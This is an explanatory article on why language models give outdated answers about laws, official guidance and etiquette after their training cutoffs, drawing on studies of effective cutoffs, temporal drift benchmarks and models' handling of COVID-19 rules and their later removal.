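# Norm changes after language models' training cutoffs, from COVID-19 to the Dobbs decision

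## What happens when a norm changes after a model's training data ends?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that their developers collect up to a date called the training cutoff. The data contain little or no text from after that date, but laws, official advice and manners keep changing. The US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in June 2022, nine months after the training cutoff of the original ChatGPT and five months before OpenAI released it. Anyone who asked ChatGPT about abortion law that winter risked getting an outdated answer, one that had once been correct and that the model presented as still correct.

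A norm is a shared rule about what people should or may do, including etiquette, official guidance, and law. Many norms have changed abruptly since 2020. Mask and distancing rules appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic and were later lifted. Medical bodies revised their guidelines, offices adopted hybrid work, and American courts and presidents changed the limits on affirmative action and diversity programs. Universities and journals wrote rules on AI-generated text, a subject that rarely came up before late 2022.

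### How a model learns, and how long it stays in use

A language model is first trained to predict text. A program gives the model a passage without its next word, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the actual next word becomes slightly more probable. Developers call this stage pretraining and repeat the step over trillions of words. In post-training, they use examples and ratings of good answers to turn the predictor into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on a mix of public web pages, other datasets and text from other models, and then underwent "substantial post-training".

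A model's parameters stop changing when training ends. A model that answers closed-book, without search or supplied documents, can rely only on those parameters. A search-enabled model can look up current pages before answering, but it may not always do so.

Developers could keep training a finished model on new text, but they seldom do. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), this is often impractical for large models, and small additions of new data can damage what the model learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore mostly wait until the next model to add newer knowledge.

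The older model stays on sale in the meantime. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for software developers, gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data, June 2026 as its release date and June 2027 as its earliest retirement date. People will therefore be using it at least 17 months after its training data ends. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, whose training data ends in August 2023. Models with downloadable parameters, such as Meta's Llama series, have no real retirement date, since anyone with a copy can keep running them.

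A developer can fill a gap in a model's knowledge by adding a notice to its instructions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced one from the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5. It states that Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1, and that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". This works for a handful of facts, but nobody writes such notices for every statute and guideline.

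### What makes an answer correct

An answer about the law is correct if it matches the statutes and court decisions in force in the relevant place. Legal changes usually come with a date and an explicit text. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, decided in June 2022, explicitly overruled the earlier abortion cases, so a grader can check an answer against it.

Official guidance, such as a recommendation on cancer screening, is current if it appears in the latest edition from the body that issued it. Two reputable medical bodies may recommend different things at the same time, and old editions often stay online with no notice that they have been replaced.

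No official body sets or publishes the rules of etiquette. Whether to shake hands, or to warn a host about a cough, depends on what the people nearby expect, and those expectations change faster in some towns than in others. Even careful graders who consult surveys and advice columns may disagree about whether a model's answer is outdated or merely cautious.

A single practice can fall under all of these headings. In April 2022 a federal judge struck down the US mask requirement on planes, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) continued to recommend masks there. No authority settled whether it was rude to sit next to someone without one. A model asked in 2023 whether to wear a mask on a flight could therefore give an answer that was outdated on the law, correct on the guidance and different from what other passengers expected.

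Researchers mostly measure outdated answers with questions about officeholders, sports coaches and company owners. Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata record the day on which these facts change. A court ruling is fairly similar to such facts, but etiquette has little in common with them, so the results apply to etiquette only by analogy.

### Routes to an outdated answer

Whether a model's answer is outdated depends on three dates, which Zhang and Choi (2023) distinguish in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*: the date of the model's training data, the date of any documents it retrieves, and the date of the question. A model can give an outdated answer because the change is missing from its training data, because older text outnumbers text that reflects the change, or because it retrieves the current text but still follows the old rule.

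**The change is missing from the data.** *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 2, when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, named Tom Wolf, who left office in January 2023. The model's data end in September 2022, so no rewording of the question could have produced the right name, except by luck. Similarly, in 2022 Margatina, Wang and colleagues asked two widely used versions of RoBERTa, a model from 2019, to name the British prime minister, and the models named earlier ones (*Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift*, 2023).

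Such gaps can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhang and Choi used a set of search questions for which 48% of the answers changed between 2018 and 2021. Two question-answering systems built on 2018 data got 36% and 38% of the questions right when graded against the 2018 answers, and about 17% each when graded against the 2021 answers. Those systems are now outdated, but accuracy would still roughly halve for a system that stayed the same while half the answers changed.

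Ideally, a model would admit when it doesn't know about a change. Pęzik and colleagues asked models about dated news events and told them to write "I don't know" when they did not know. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the time for events after its last measured cutoff, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined 13% of the time. Models are probably less likely to admit ignorance about a changed norm than about a news event, because they have already learned an answer based on the old norm.

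The model's confidence doesn't reveal the error either. Elbadry and colleagues found that in six models, the usual measures of uncertainty were no better than chance at identifying facts that had since changed, scoring 0.49 to 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector they trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.83 to 0.95, but ordinary users don't see that activity.

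Pęzik and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 70B a safety question that depended on whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for action. The model applied higher American thresholds and expressed no doubt, although 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. But EU limits do not bind American factories, so part of the error was the model's choice of country, and a model with newer data might have made the same choice.

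**Older text outnumbers the change.** A model can give an outdated answer even when its training data includes text about the change. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens. Pretraining generally ignores when a document was written, so sentences that place the basketball player LeBron James with the Cavaliers compete with sentences that place him with the Lakers as if all were equally current. The paper calls the result averaging.

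An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a training collection holds 1,000 passages that state the old rule and 100 that state the new one, alike in every other way, and that a user's question gives no date. Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to the old rule. Pretraining pushes *p* towards the value that makes the whole collection most probable, which means the value that maximizes

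1,000 ln *p* + 100 ln(1 − *p*).

The maximum is at *p* = 1,000/1,100, or about 91%, which leaves about 9% for the new rule. If the chatbot samples its answers in these proportions, one user in eleven gets the new rule on average. If it always gives the most likely answer, every user gets the old rule, even though the new one appears a hundred times in its training data.

Now suppose the question mentions the year 2023, which appears in 80 of the new passages and 20 of the old ones. Passages with the new rule then outnumber those with the old rule four to one among those that fit the question, and the model gives the new rule with a probability of 80%. The developer could also count each new passage ten times during training, which would give the two rules equal weight overall.

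Real models are less simple because they respond to wording and context, post-training changes how likely each answer is, and an article about a change usually mentions both the old rule and the new one. The premise still holds, though. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. Dhingra and colleagues found that, on questions whose answers stay valid for less than five years, a model trained without dates did worse than models trained on a single year's text. Labelling every training document with its year raised the score on questions from 2010 to 2018 only slightly, from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100. Medicine has the same imbalance, and researchers have counted the old studies in training data.

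An error by Llama 2 contrasts with the Pennsylvania case. Elbadry and colleagues asked the model who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, and it named Thomas Tuchel. Tuchel left the club in December 2020, and two successors had taken over by the time the model's training data ended 21 months later.

More recent tests distinguish this failure from a lack of knowledge. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined only cases in which a model gave the older fact by default but could demonstrably produce the newer one. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. These figures do not show what share of all outdated answers a date would correct, because the study excluded facts the model lacked.

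Models can also retain old knowledge after all the text stating it has been replaced. In an experiment with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) rewrote every training passage partway through training to give a new answer. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but still confirmed the old one when asked to check it. The paper attributes this to the fact that nothing in the data declared the old answer void. A court makes such a declaration when it overrules a precedent, and thousands of articles repeat it, but hardly anyone writes that a custom is over when people stop bumping elbows.

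**A model can have the current text and still follow the old rule.** Search mostly fixes both problems when it returns one clear document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied passage in 94% to 100% of cases.

Models can still give the old answer when the supplied text contradicts their training or includes outdated information. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse when the supplied text contradicted what the model had learned in training, even on tasks that required only the supplied text. *BlindToChange* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues in which outdated documents led to wrong answers even when the search also returned current documents about the same fact. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes a model that often repeated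 an outdated fact from its input even though the input also contained the correction. A legal research tool made this kind of error when it relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 abortion ruling, after *Dobbs* had overruled it.

A safeguard meant to catch errors can also cause a system to give outdated answers. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a system that weighs a model's own knowledge against a database to catch mistakes in the database. For facts that change over time, the system sometimes used the model's outdated knowledge instead of the current entry. The paper recommends relying almost entirely on the supplied source for such facts.

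All of this assumes that the model has the current text. *BlindToChange* points out that an AI agent will search for that text only if it first suspects that what it recalls is out of date. Otherwise, it answers from memory, even when it could search.

### Stated cutoffs and effective cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is the date its training data ends. Its effective cutoff on a subject is the date its answers on that subject reflect, which is often earlier and can differ between subjects. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defined the effective cutoff and estimated it using the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles. The researchers collected a version of each article for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well a model predicted the words of each version. The month with the best predictions is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

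That month fell in mid-2019 for RedPajama, a model whose data include a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Its training data were public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases contain much old material. The filters meant to remove duplicates had also missed many near-copies.

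By contrast, models trained on the Pile, an older open collection, had an effective cutoff of March 2020 for Wikipedia. The Pile's makers had deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Models trained on a version of the data without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. These results show the effect from the invented 1,000-to-100 example at full scale, with the repeats acting as the weighting remedy.

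In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues tested which year's answers models give when a question doesn't specify a date. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored every reply by its word overlap with the correct answer for each year. The replies matched answers from many different years. Llama 2, whose training data ended in September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019.

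The largest Llama 2 scored 17.2 out of 100 against the 2022 answers. Its score rose to 55.9 when each reply was compared with the answer from whichever year matched it best, so many of its "wrong" answers had once been right. Adding the words "as of year 2022" and five worked examples to the question raised the 2022 score to 27.4. Further training on 2022 answers to other questions raised it to 27.9, a relative gain of 62%, without any date in the question. Since none of the test questions appeared in this training, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training brought out knowledge already in the model. A manual check of 200 questions found 92.5% of them sound, which leaves some noise but not enough to explain a three-year lag.

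In 2021, Dhingra and colleagues worried that models would lose information about the distant past, because the web keeps growing and recent documents outnumber old ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect instead that training data covers the last year or two before a cutoff thinly, because much of the writing about that period does not exist yet. Both can be true, but the second problem is more pressing for norms, since the training data may contain little more about a rule change shortly before the cutoff than about one after it.

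LLMLagBench, a newer benchmark from late 2025, estimates when a model's knowledge of the news drops off. Pęzik and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then checked them by hand and kept the 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict, about seven for each week of news. DeepSeek-V3 also graded each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method found the dates at which a model's scores drop. For some models, the drop matches the developer's stated cutoff. Scores drop in October 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and in November 2024 for xAI's Grok 4, as stated. Scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b drop in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff of July 2024. Asking a model for its cutoff can give the wrong date. When asked, gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, and Grok 4 gave a date a year too early.

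Claude Sonnet 4's average score drops twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may come from separate phases of training. But at least a dozen models from nine companies also drop in February 2023, and a shared cause, perhaps in the questions or in the web sources that all developers use, seems likelier than a dozen matching training histories. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to decline recent questions looks the same as one that lacks the facts.

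The benchmark also includes questions about new events, which have no older answer that a model could give instead. It can show where the training data become sparse, but not how long a model keeps giving a rule that has been replaced, so for norms its dates are best read as the latest plausible ones.

None of these measurements covers the models on sale at the end of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *The Future of Facts*, which tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball and lottery results from 2002 to 2024. Both models became reliable earlier on the subjects with more coverage, which suggests that the amount of text still matters for large recent models.

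### The main events beside the cutoffs

Developers do not all mean the same thing by a cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is February 2025, but its training data ends in July 2025, according to the company's help page. The gap has closed or nearly closed for the newest models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all the company's current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026.

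The table sorts models by which of six changes was the last before their stated cutoffs. T5, in the top row, is a Google model that many early studies used.

| Change | Models whose data end after it and before the next change | Source of the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| *(before all six)* | T5: April 2019 | Dhingra and colleagues |
| **March 2020:** the World Health Organization calls COVID-19 a pandemic | GPT-3.5 Turbo: September 2021 | Pęzik and colleagues |
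| **June 2022:** *Dobbs* ends the federal abortion right | Llama 2: September 2022 | Zhao and colleagues |
| **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and rules on AI-generated work follow | none of the models listed here | |
| **June 2023:** the US Supreme Court rules against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina | Claude 3 Opus: August 2023; GPT-4o: October 2023; Llama 3.1 and 3.3: December 2023; gpt-oss-120b: July 2024; Grok 4: November 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
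| **January 2025:** President Trump orders an end to federal diversity, equity and inclusion programs | Claude Sonnet 4: March 2025; Claude Haiku 4.5: July 2025; Claude Opus 4.6: August 2025 | Anthropic, July 2025 and June 2026 |
| **January 2026:** the CDC revises the US childhood vaccine schedule | Claude Fable 5: January 2026; GPT-6 Astra: April 2026; Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5: June 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Anthropic |

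A model's place in a row means only that its training data could contain the change. Claude Fable 5 is in the last row, but its data end in the same month as the new vaccine schedule, which left little time for people to write about it. Claude Sonnet 4's placement is equally doubtful for the diversity orders. Its training data run to March 2025, but its accuracy on news questions drops sharply in December 2024, a month before the president signed the orders. The stated cutoff for gpt-oss-120b is a year after the admissions ruling, but its measured cutoff leaves less than three months of text about the ruling.

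## What did models trained before 2020 make of pandemic life?

Models trained before 2020 could not have learned the pandemic's rules. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020, reports that the model learned mostly from web pages that Common Crawl had saved between 2016 and 2019. Those pages did not mention COVID-19 or American supermarkets turning away shoppers without masks, and "lockdown" in them usually meant a locked school or prison. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, which researchers still used widely in 2020, were trained on even older data.

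These models' training text covered SARS, seasonal flu and surgical masks. It therefore included general rules for outbreaks, but nothing to indicate that one was under way.

### How unfamiliar the new words were

Researchers measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model by its perplexity. If the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

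A perplexity of 22 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among 22 equally likely words.

For *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained twelve small models of the same design, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, using only news and Wikipedia text that existed by the end of that year. Models whose training text ended before 2020 had very high perplexity on "COVID-19" and "coronavirus", while later models had far lower perplexity. All twelve scored almost the same on general tests, so the difference very probably comes from the training text.

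A model can still handle a new word once it appears in the text the model is given. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a model on news up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from the next two years. They identified 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", and cite "COVID-19" as the most notable later case. The model's perplexity was 110 for these words and 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article and 76 the second time, if the first was still within the text the model could use. A model 60% larger went out of date just as fast, which suggests that GPT-3's size alone did not help it with the pandemic.

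### Recorded outputs about the pandemic

The most relevant recorded outputs come from GPT-2. *The workweek is the best time to start a family* (2020) trained the model further to write claims for debates, then tested it on two pandemic topics, each given with the opening sentence of a Wikipedia article. For the motion that coronavirus face masks should be mandatory, the researchers judged 12 of 20 claims coherent and relevant. One claim called masks "the best way to keep people safe". The irrelevant claims mentioned Ebola, diarrhoea and mosquito bites. For a motion to subsidize COVID-19 drug development, only 4 of 20 claims were usable. Many of the others concerned HIV or the opioid crisis, and one proposed making artificial sweeteners in food a crime.

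The paper attributes this to discussions of masks as protection against disease from long before 2020. That is plausible, and it means GPT-2 could defend a pandemic norm without knowing about the pandemic. But the motion proposed the mask rule, and the researchers had trained the model to argue about motions, so we can't tell from its claims whether it would have mentioned masks to someone who asked how to behave on a bus.

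The evidence for GPT-3 is anecdotal. GPT-3 Demo's *GPT-3 Covid-19* summarizes an experiment by Thomas Smith of the company Gado Images, who told the model about the virus and then asked it questions. GPT-3 got some things wrong, but it correctly described the virus as airborne and masks as important. The summary doesn't give the wording of the questions or the number of attempts. It notes that the information Smith used was available by February 2020, when the CDC was still advising healthy people against wearing masks. A grader following CDC guidance would have marked the mask answer wrong that month but right in April.

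Other statements about GPT-3 are inferences from its training dates. Lohn writes in CSET's *It's the worry that creeps in whenever people write about GPT-3* that the model had no firm grasp of "COVID" because its training data predated the pandemic. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) similarly write in *No News is Good News* that GPT-3 could not reliably generate information about events after 2019, but they did not test this claim.

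Models from this period sometimes gave outdated information even when summarizing a current article. PEGASUS, a summarization model, called President Biden "Vice President" in its summary of a 2021 CNN story about his orders to speed up vaccination. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) report this case in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, along with a larger check on news from 2020 to 2022. They found outdated information in about 40% of PEGASUS's summaries of BBC stories but only 4% of its summaries of CNN stories. They attribute much of the problem to the examples used to train summarizers. BBC summaries often include details that the article lacks, which teaches a model to fill them in from memory, while CNN summaries mostly copy the article. The researchers chose stories about politicians whose offices had changed, so the rate for ordinary news would be lower.

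### TimeLMs: the same tweets, quarter by quarter

GPT-3 is over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and learned from a different collection of text, so comparing the two can't show the effect of the text's date. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by updating a single model. They started with RoBERTa, trained it on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, and then added 4.2 million tweets from each quarter of 2020 and 2021, saving a copy after every update. The copies therefore share the same design, and each differs from the previous one only by the added quarter of tweets. The researchers sampled English tweets evenly across each quarter and removed near-duplicates and tweets from the most active accounts, which are often bots.

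The researchers then gave each copy the same tweets with a word missing. The table shows each copy's three most probable words, in order.

| Tweets up to | "So glad I'm ___ vaccinated." | "I keep forgetting to bring a ___." |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | not, getting, self | bag, purse, charger |
| June 2020 | not, getting, fully | mask, bag, purse |
| September 2020 | not, getting, fully | mask, bag, purse |
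| December 2020 | not, getting, fully | bag, purse, charger |
| March 2021 | getting, not, fully | purse, charger, bag |
| June 2021 | fully, getting, not | bag, charger, lighter |
| September 2021 | fully, getting, not | charger, bag, purse |
| December 2021 | fully, getting, not | bag, lighter, charger |

The top vaccination answer changed as the campaign progressed. It became "getting" in early 2021, when many people were waiting for a dose or had just had one, and "fully" in the spring.

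"Mask" was the top answer in the spring and summer of 2020 but had dropped out of the top three by December, even though most American states still required masks. People probably tweeted about forgotten masks while masks were new and stopped once carrying one became a habit. The answers therefore reflect what people were writing about, which can differ from the rule they were following. People may write little about a norm they take for granted, so a model can miss it even if its data are current.

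Two example sentences are also little evidence to draw conclusions from. The table gives only the order of the words, so a small change in probability could have moved "mask" from first place to fourth. The model in the first row isn't truly pre-pandemic either, since its data run to the end of March 2020, and Loureiro and colleagues do not list the answers of the version whose data stop in 2019.

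Their larger test used 300,000 unseen tweets per quarter and a version of perplexity suited to fill-in-the-blank models. The March 2020 model scored 13.7% worse on tweets from the end of 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter. Each of the seven later updates lowered perplexity on tweets from the quarter it added. The spring 2020 update lowered it most, by 4.0%, while the other six lowered it by 2.2% to 3.3%. The start of the pandemic did make tweets unusually hard to predict, but most words in a tweet are ordinary ones that the pandemic didn't affect.

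Later copies had also learned from more tweets, which could have improved them regardless of date. To check this, the researchers trained one copy on twice the usual number of tweets from the third quarter of 2021, so that its total matched that of the fourth-quarter copy. On fourth-quarter tweets, the standard third-quarter copy had a perplexity of 4.565, the copy with extra tweets 4.534 and the fourth-quarter copy 4.463. The extra tweets thus account for 0.031 of the 0.102 improvement, or about 30%, and newer text for the rest. This is one comparison from one quarter, but it supports attributing the differences across the series mainly to date.

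Average figures are a poor guide to any single norm because models go out of date faster on some subjects than others. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, trained GPT-2 for eight tasks on text from different years. Over five years, its score for guessing a politician's party from a tweet fell by as much as 40 points out of 100, while its score for guessing the stars in a restaurant review fell by about one point. Lazaridou and colleagues likewise found that news about politics and sport became unfamiliar to models faster than news about lifestyle. Manners usually change slowly, so without the pandemic, a model trained in 2019 would probably have given acceptable etiquette advice for years.

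### Early attempts to close the gap

Researchers could not retrain GPT-3 on new text in 2020, as *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models* (2021) notes, so they worked with GPT-2 and BERT.

In *A Qualitative Evaluation of Language Models on Automatic Question-Answering for COVID-19*, Oniani and Wang (2020) retrained a version of GPT-2 on 9,000 research papers about COVID-19 and related coronaviruses. Its answers were long and mostly irrelevant, so they added a filter that kept the five sentences closest in meaning to the question. They tried four filters on twelve questions, five times each, and two medical experts rated the 240 answers. The average rating was 4.02 out of 5, and the best filter, based on BERT, averaged 4.23.

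These ratings measure relevance more than truth. An answer could get full marks if it was on topic and was clearly an attempt to answer the question. When asked how the virus spreads, the model listed "wild birds, including chickens, geese, mule deer, herons, and turkey" as the only known animal hosts linked to transmission to humans. Birds were not known hosts of the virus, and mule deer are not birds. The collection also covered older coronaviruses, some of which do infect poultry, which may be why the model listed birds. Answers to this question still averaged 4.2. Answers to the question closest to everyday conduct, about measures other than drugs and vaccines, averaged 3.8.

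The experts also disagreed a good deal. The correlation between their ratings was 0.39 on the first 20 answers. They then met and agreed on scores for those 20, but the overall correlation was still only 0.52. Oniani and Wang did not have them rate answers from the original GPT-2, so the study can't show how much the retraining improved the model.

Tweets were the other obvious source of new text. *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models* retrained GPT-2 on them to find out what Twitter users believed. A model retrained this way repeats the errors in its sources as well as the new information. For example, when given a sentence that put the incubation period at 14 days, one version added that it was "12-14 days", although symptoms typically appeared after about five.

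Researchers compared BERT's scores before and after further training on pandemic tweets. Müller, Salathé and Kummervold (2020), in *COVID-Twitter-BERT*, used 22.5 million coronavirus tweets from January to April 2020. The training raised BERT's score on separating personal stories from news in COVID-19 tweets from 0.931 to 0.949 out of 1, closing 26% of the gap to a perfect score. But it also closed 25% of the gap on tweets about vaccines from 2011 to 2016, which predate COVID-19. In *Mining Coronavirus (COVID-19) Posts in Social Media* (2020), plain BERT scored 0.645 at spotting reports of infection, a version trained further on tweets from 2018 and 2019 scored 0.666, and a version trained further on early coronavirus tweets scored 0.676. Training on tweets written before the outbreak was thus enough for about two thirds of the gain, so much of what BERT had lacked was familiarity with how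 people write on Twitter.

Misinformation detectors also needed repeated updates, because new false claims kept replacing the old ones. In *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022) collected 25 months of pandemic tweets and found that detectors updated over time did significantly better than detectors trained once.

### How a missing virus becomes bad manners

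A model trained before 2020 is likely to give an odd-looking answer to a question about COVID-19, because the term wasn't in its training data. But asking whether to shake an interviewer's hand involves no unfamiliar terms, and the training data includes thousands of passages that recommend a firm handshake. The model can therefore answer fluently, but its recommendation is wrong because it doesn't account for the pandemic.

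Some invented numbers show how this can happen even if the model has learned the right rule for an epidemic. Suppose that passages set in normal times recommend the handshake 95% of the time and passages set during an outbreak recommend it 20% of the time. If 1% of the relevant training text is set during an outbreak, and the question doesn't mention one, the model recommends the handshake with a probability of

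0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.20 ≈ 94%.

In April 2020, nearly every such question came from someone living through an outbreak, and swapping the two weights to reflect this gives about 21%. Both calculations use the model's same rule for outbreaks, and only its estimate of the situation is wrong. A user could have corrected that estimate by mentioning the epidemic, as Smith apparently did with GPT-3, but people rarely explain to an adviser what everyone around them already knows.

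Going to work with a cold is a less clear case. Health agencies advised sick people to stay home well before 2020, but many employees went in anyway and some employers expected them to. A model trained on text from that period could have said that going in was acceptable or that it wasn't, and saying it was acceptable would have become much worse advice in March 2020.

All of this is inference from how models learn. None of the outputs described above contains advice to shake hands or go to the office with a cold, and nobody appears to have tested GPT-2 or GPT-3 on such questions, either in 2020 or in 2025 and 2026. Both models also lacked post-training, so they might have replied to a question about manners with a list of further questions. Newer models don't have this gap because their training data include years of writing about the pandemic.

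### Who used these models in 2020

Few people could have taken bad advice from GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI opened it to selected testers that summer, and *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, describes paid access for companies as still to come. The testers mostly wanted the model to write text. *GPT 3*, a page on Gwern.net, documents experiments from June 2020 with poems, puns and literary parodies, and *Understanding Emails and Drafting Responses* (2021) lists articles, computer code and job descriptions among the things the model could write.

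BERT mainly sorted and ranked text for other programs. Oniani and Wang did build a web chatbot from their retrained GPT-2, with a warning that its health information was for general research and no substitute for medical advice. In June 2021, Korngiebel and Mooney's *Considering the possibilities and pitfalls of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 3* still discussed GPT-3 in health care as a future possibility. By the time ChatGPT brought such models to a mass public in November 2022, the training data included the pandemic's rules.

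## Did models trained during the pandemic keep its rules after they were lifted?

The original ChatGPT's training data ended around September 2021. At that time, the United States required a negative COVID-19 test from arriving air passengers, Britain required travelers to fill in passenger locator forms, and the CDC told infected people to isolate for ten days. By ChatGPT's release in November 2022, both countries had dropped these travel rules and the CDC had cut the isolation period to five days.

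The old training data also stayed in use for a long time. *AI-Driven Patient Education in Chronic Kidney Disease*, which tested ChatGPT on kidney guidelines, reports that answers from the September 2023 version commonly included a note that its information ended in September 2021. Users who read the note could at least tell that newer rules might exist.

ChatGPT could therefore easily have presented pandemic rules as current after governments had lifted them, but there is little evidence on whether it did. Researchers tested its knowledge of COVID-19 several times, but they mostly asked about the disease, vaccines and treatment, and some of the rules were still in force at the time.

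### When the rules ended

Britain was one of the first large economies to drop its travel rules. From March 18, 2022, nobody entering the country needed a test or a locator form, according to the UK government's *All COVID-19 travel restrictions removed in the UK* (2022). The United States required air passengers to show a negative test or proof of recovery until June 12, 2022, when the CDC (2022) rescinded its order.

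In May 2023, the World Health Organization ended the international emergency it had declared in January 2020. In the same statement, the WHO (2023) advised countries to keep lifting travel measures and not to require proof of COVID-19 vaccination from travelers. The United States dropped its vaccination requirement for international air travelers at the end of May 11, the day its public health emergency expired, according to the White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Will End COVID-19 Vaccination Requirements for Federal Employees* (2023). That requirement had taken effect in November 2021, so the original ChatGPT's training data could have included only the plan for it.

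The CDC's isolation advice lasted longest. The agency cut the period from ten days to five in late 2021 and kept the five-day advice after the federal emergency ended (CIDRAP, *CDC announces new respiratory virus guidance, ends COVID isolation policy*). On March 1, 2024, it replaced this with a single set of advice for COVID-19, flu and other respiratory viruses (CDC, 2024). The new advice was to stay home until symptoms have been improving for at least 24 hours and any fever has gone without the help of medication.

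| Rule or status | Ended | Advice that remained |
|---|---|---|
| UK tests and locator forms for arrivals | March 18, 2022 | none in the announcement, though the government kept plans for future variants |
| Negative test before flying to the US | June 12, 2022 | take a test within three days of departure, and don't travel if sick |
| WHO international emergency | May 5, 2023 | keep up vaccination, especially of high-priority groups |
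| US vaccination requirement for international air travelers | May 11, 2023 | vaccination itself |
| Five days of isolation in the US | March 1, 2024 | stay home while sick, then take extra care for five days |

The last column matters for grading because cautious advice often remained in place after the rule ended, as it did with masks on planes. In late June 2022, the CDC still recommended a test before flying to the United States but no longer required one, so a model could correctly advise a passenger to get tested but was out of date if it said the test was required for boarding.

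Isolation advice is even easier to misjudge because both the old and new guidance mention five days. "Stay home for five days" became outdated in March 2024. But the CDC still encouraged people to take precautions for the first five days after returning to normal activities, such as wearing a well-fitting mask, keeping their distance and getting tested, especially around people over 65 or with weakened immune systems. A model that told someone who had just recovered from COVID-19 to wear a mask when visiting an elderly relative was giving current advice. The change also applied only to community settings, not health care settings.

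A model with data up to September 2021 would probably have given a different outdated answer, since it had learned the ten-day isolation period. That period was already wrong when ChatGPT came out, though the CDC still told infected people to isolate.

### ChatGPT's answers compared with the WHO's

The most relevant test of ChatGPT against official information is *Potential and Limitations of ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0*, by Wang, Gao and colleagues (Journal of Medical Internet Research, December 2023). They asked both versions of ChatGPT 487 questions from the WHO's website, on subjects that included prevention, vaccination and travel, starting a fresh conversation for each question. Two clinicians from Chinese hospitals scored the answers from 0 to 5 against the WHO's own, without knowing which version had produced them.

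| Average score out of 5 | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.47 | 4.15 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 4.47 |
| Relevance | 4.09 | 4.56 |
| Clarity | 3.49 | 4.09 |

The two clinicians' scores were highly consistent. Wang and colleagues also used BERT to measure how close each answer was in meaning to the WHO's, which gave averages of 0.83 and 0.85, where 1 means identical. This measure is of little use for finding outdated advice, because an answer that matches the official text except for one old number would still get a high score.

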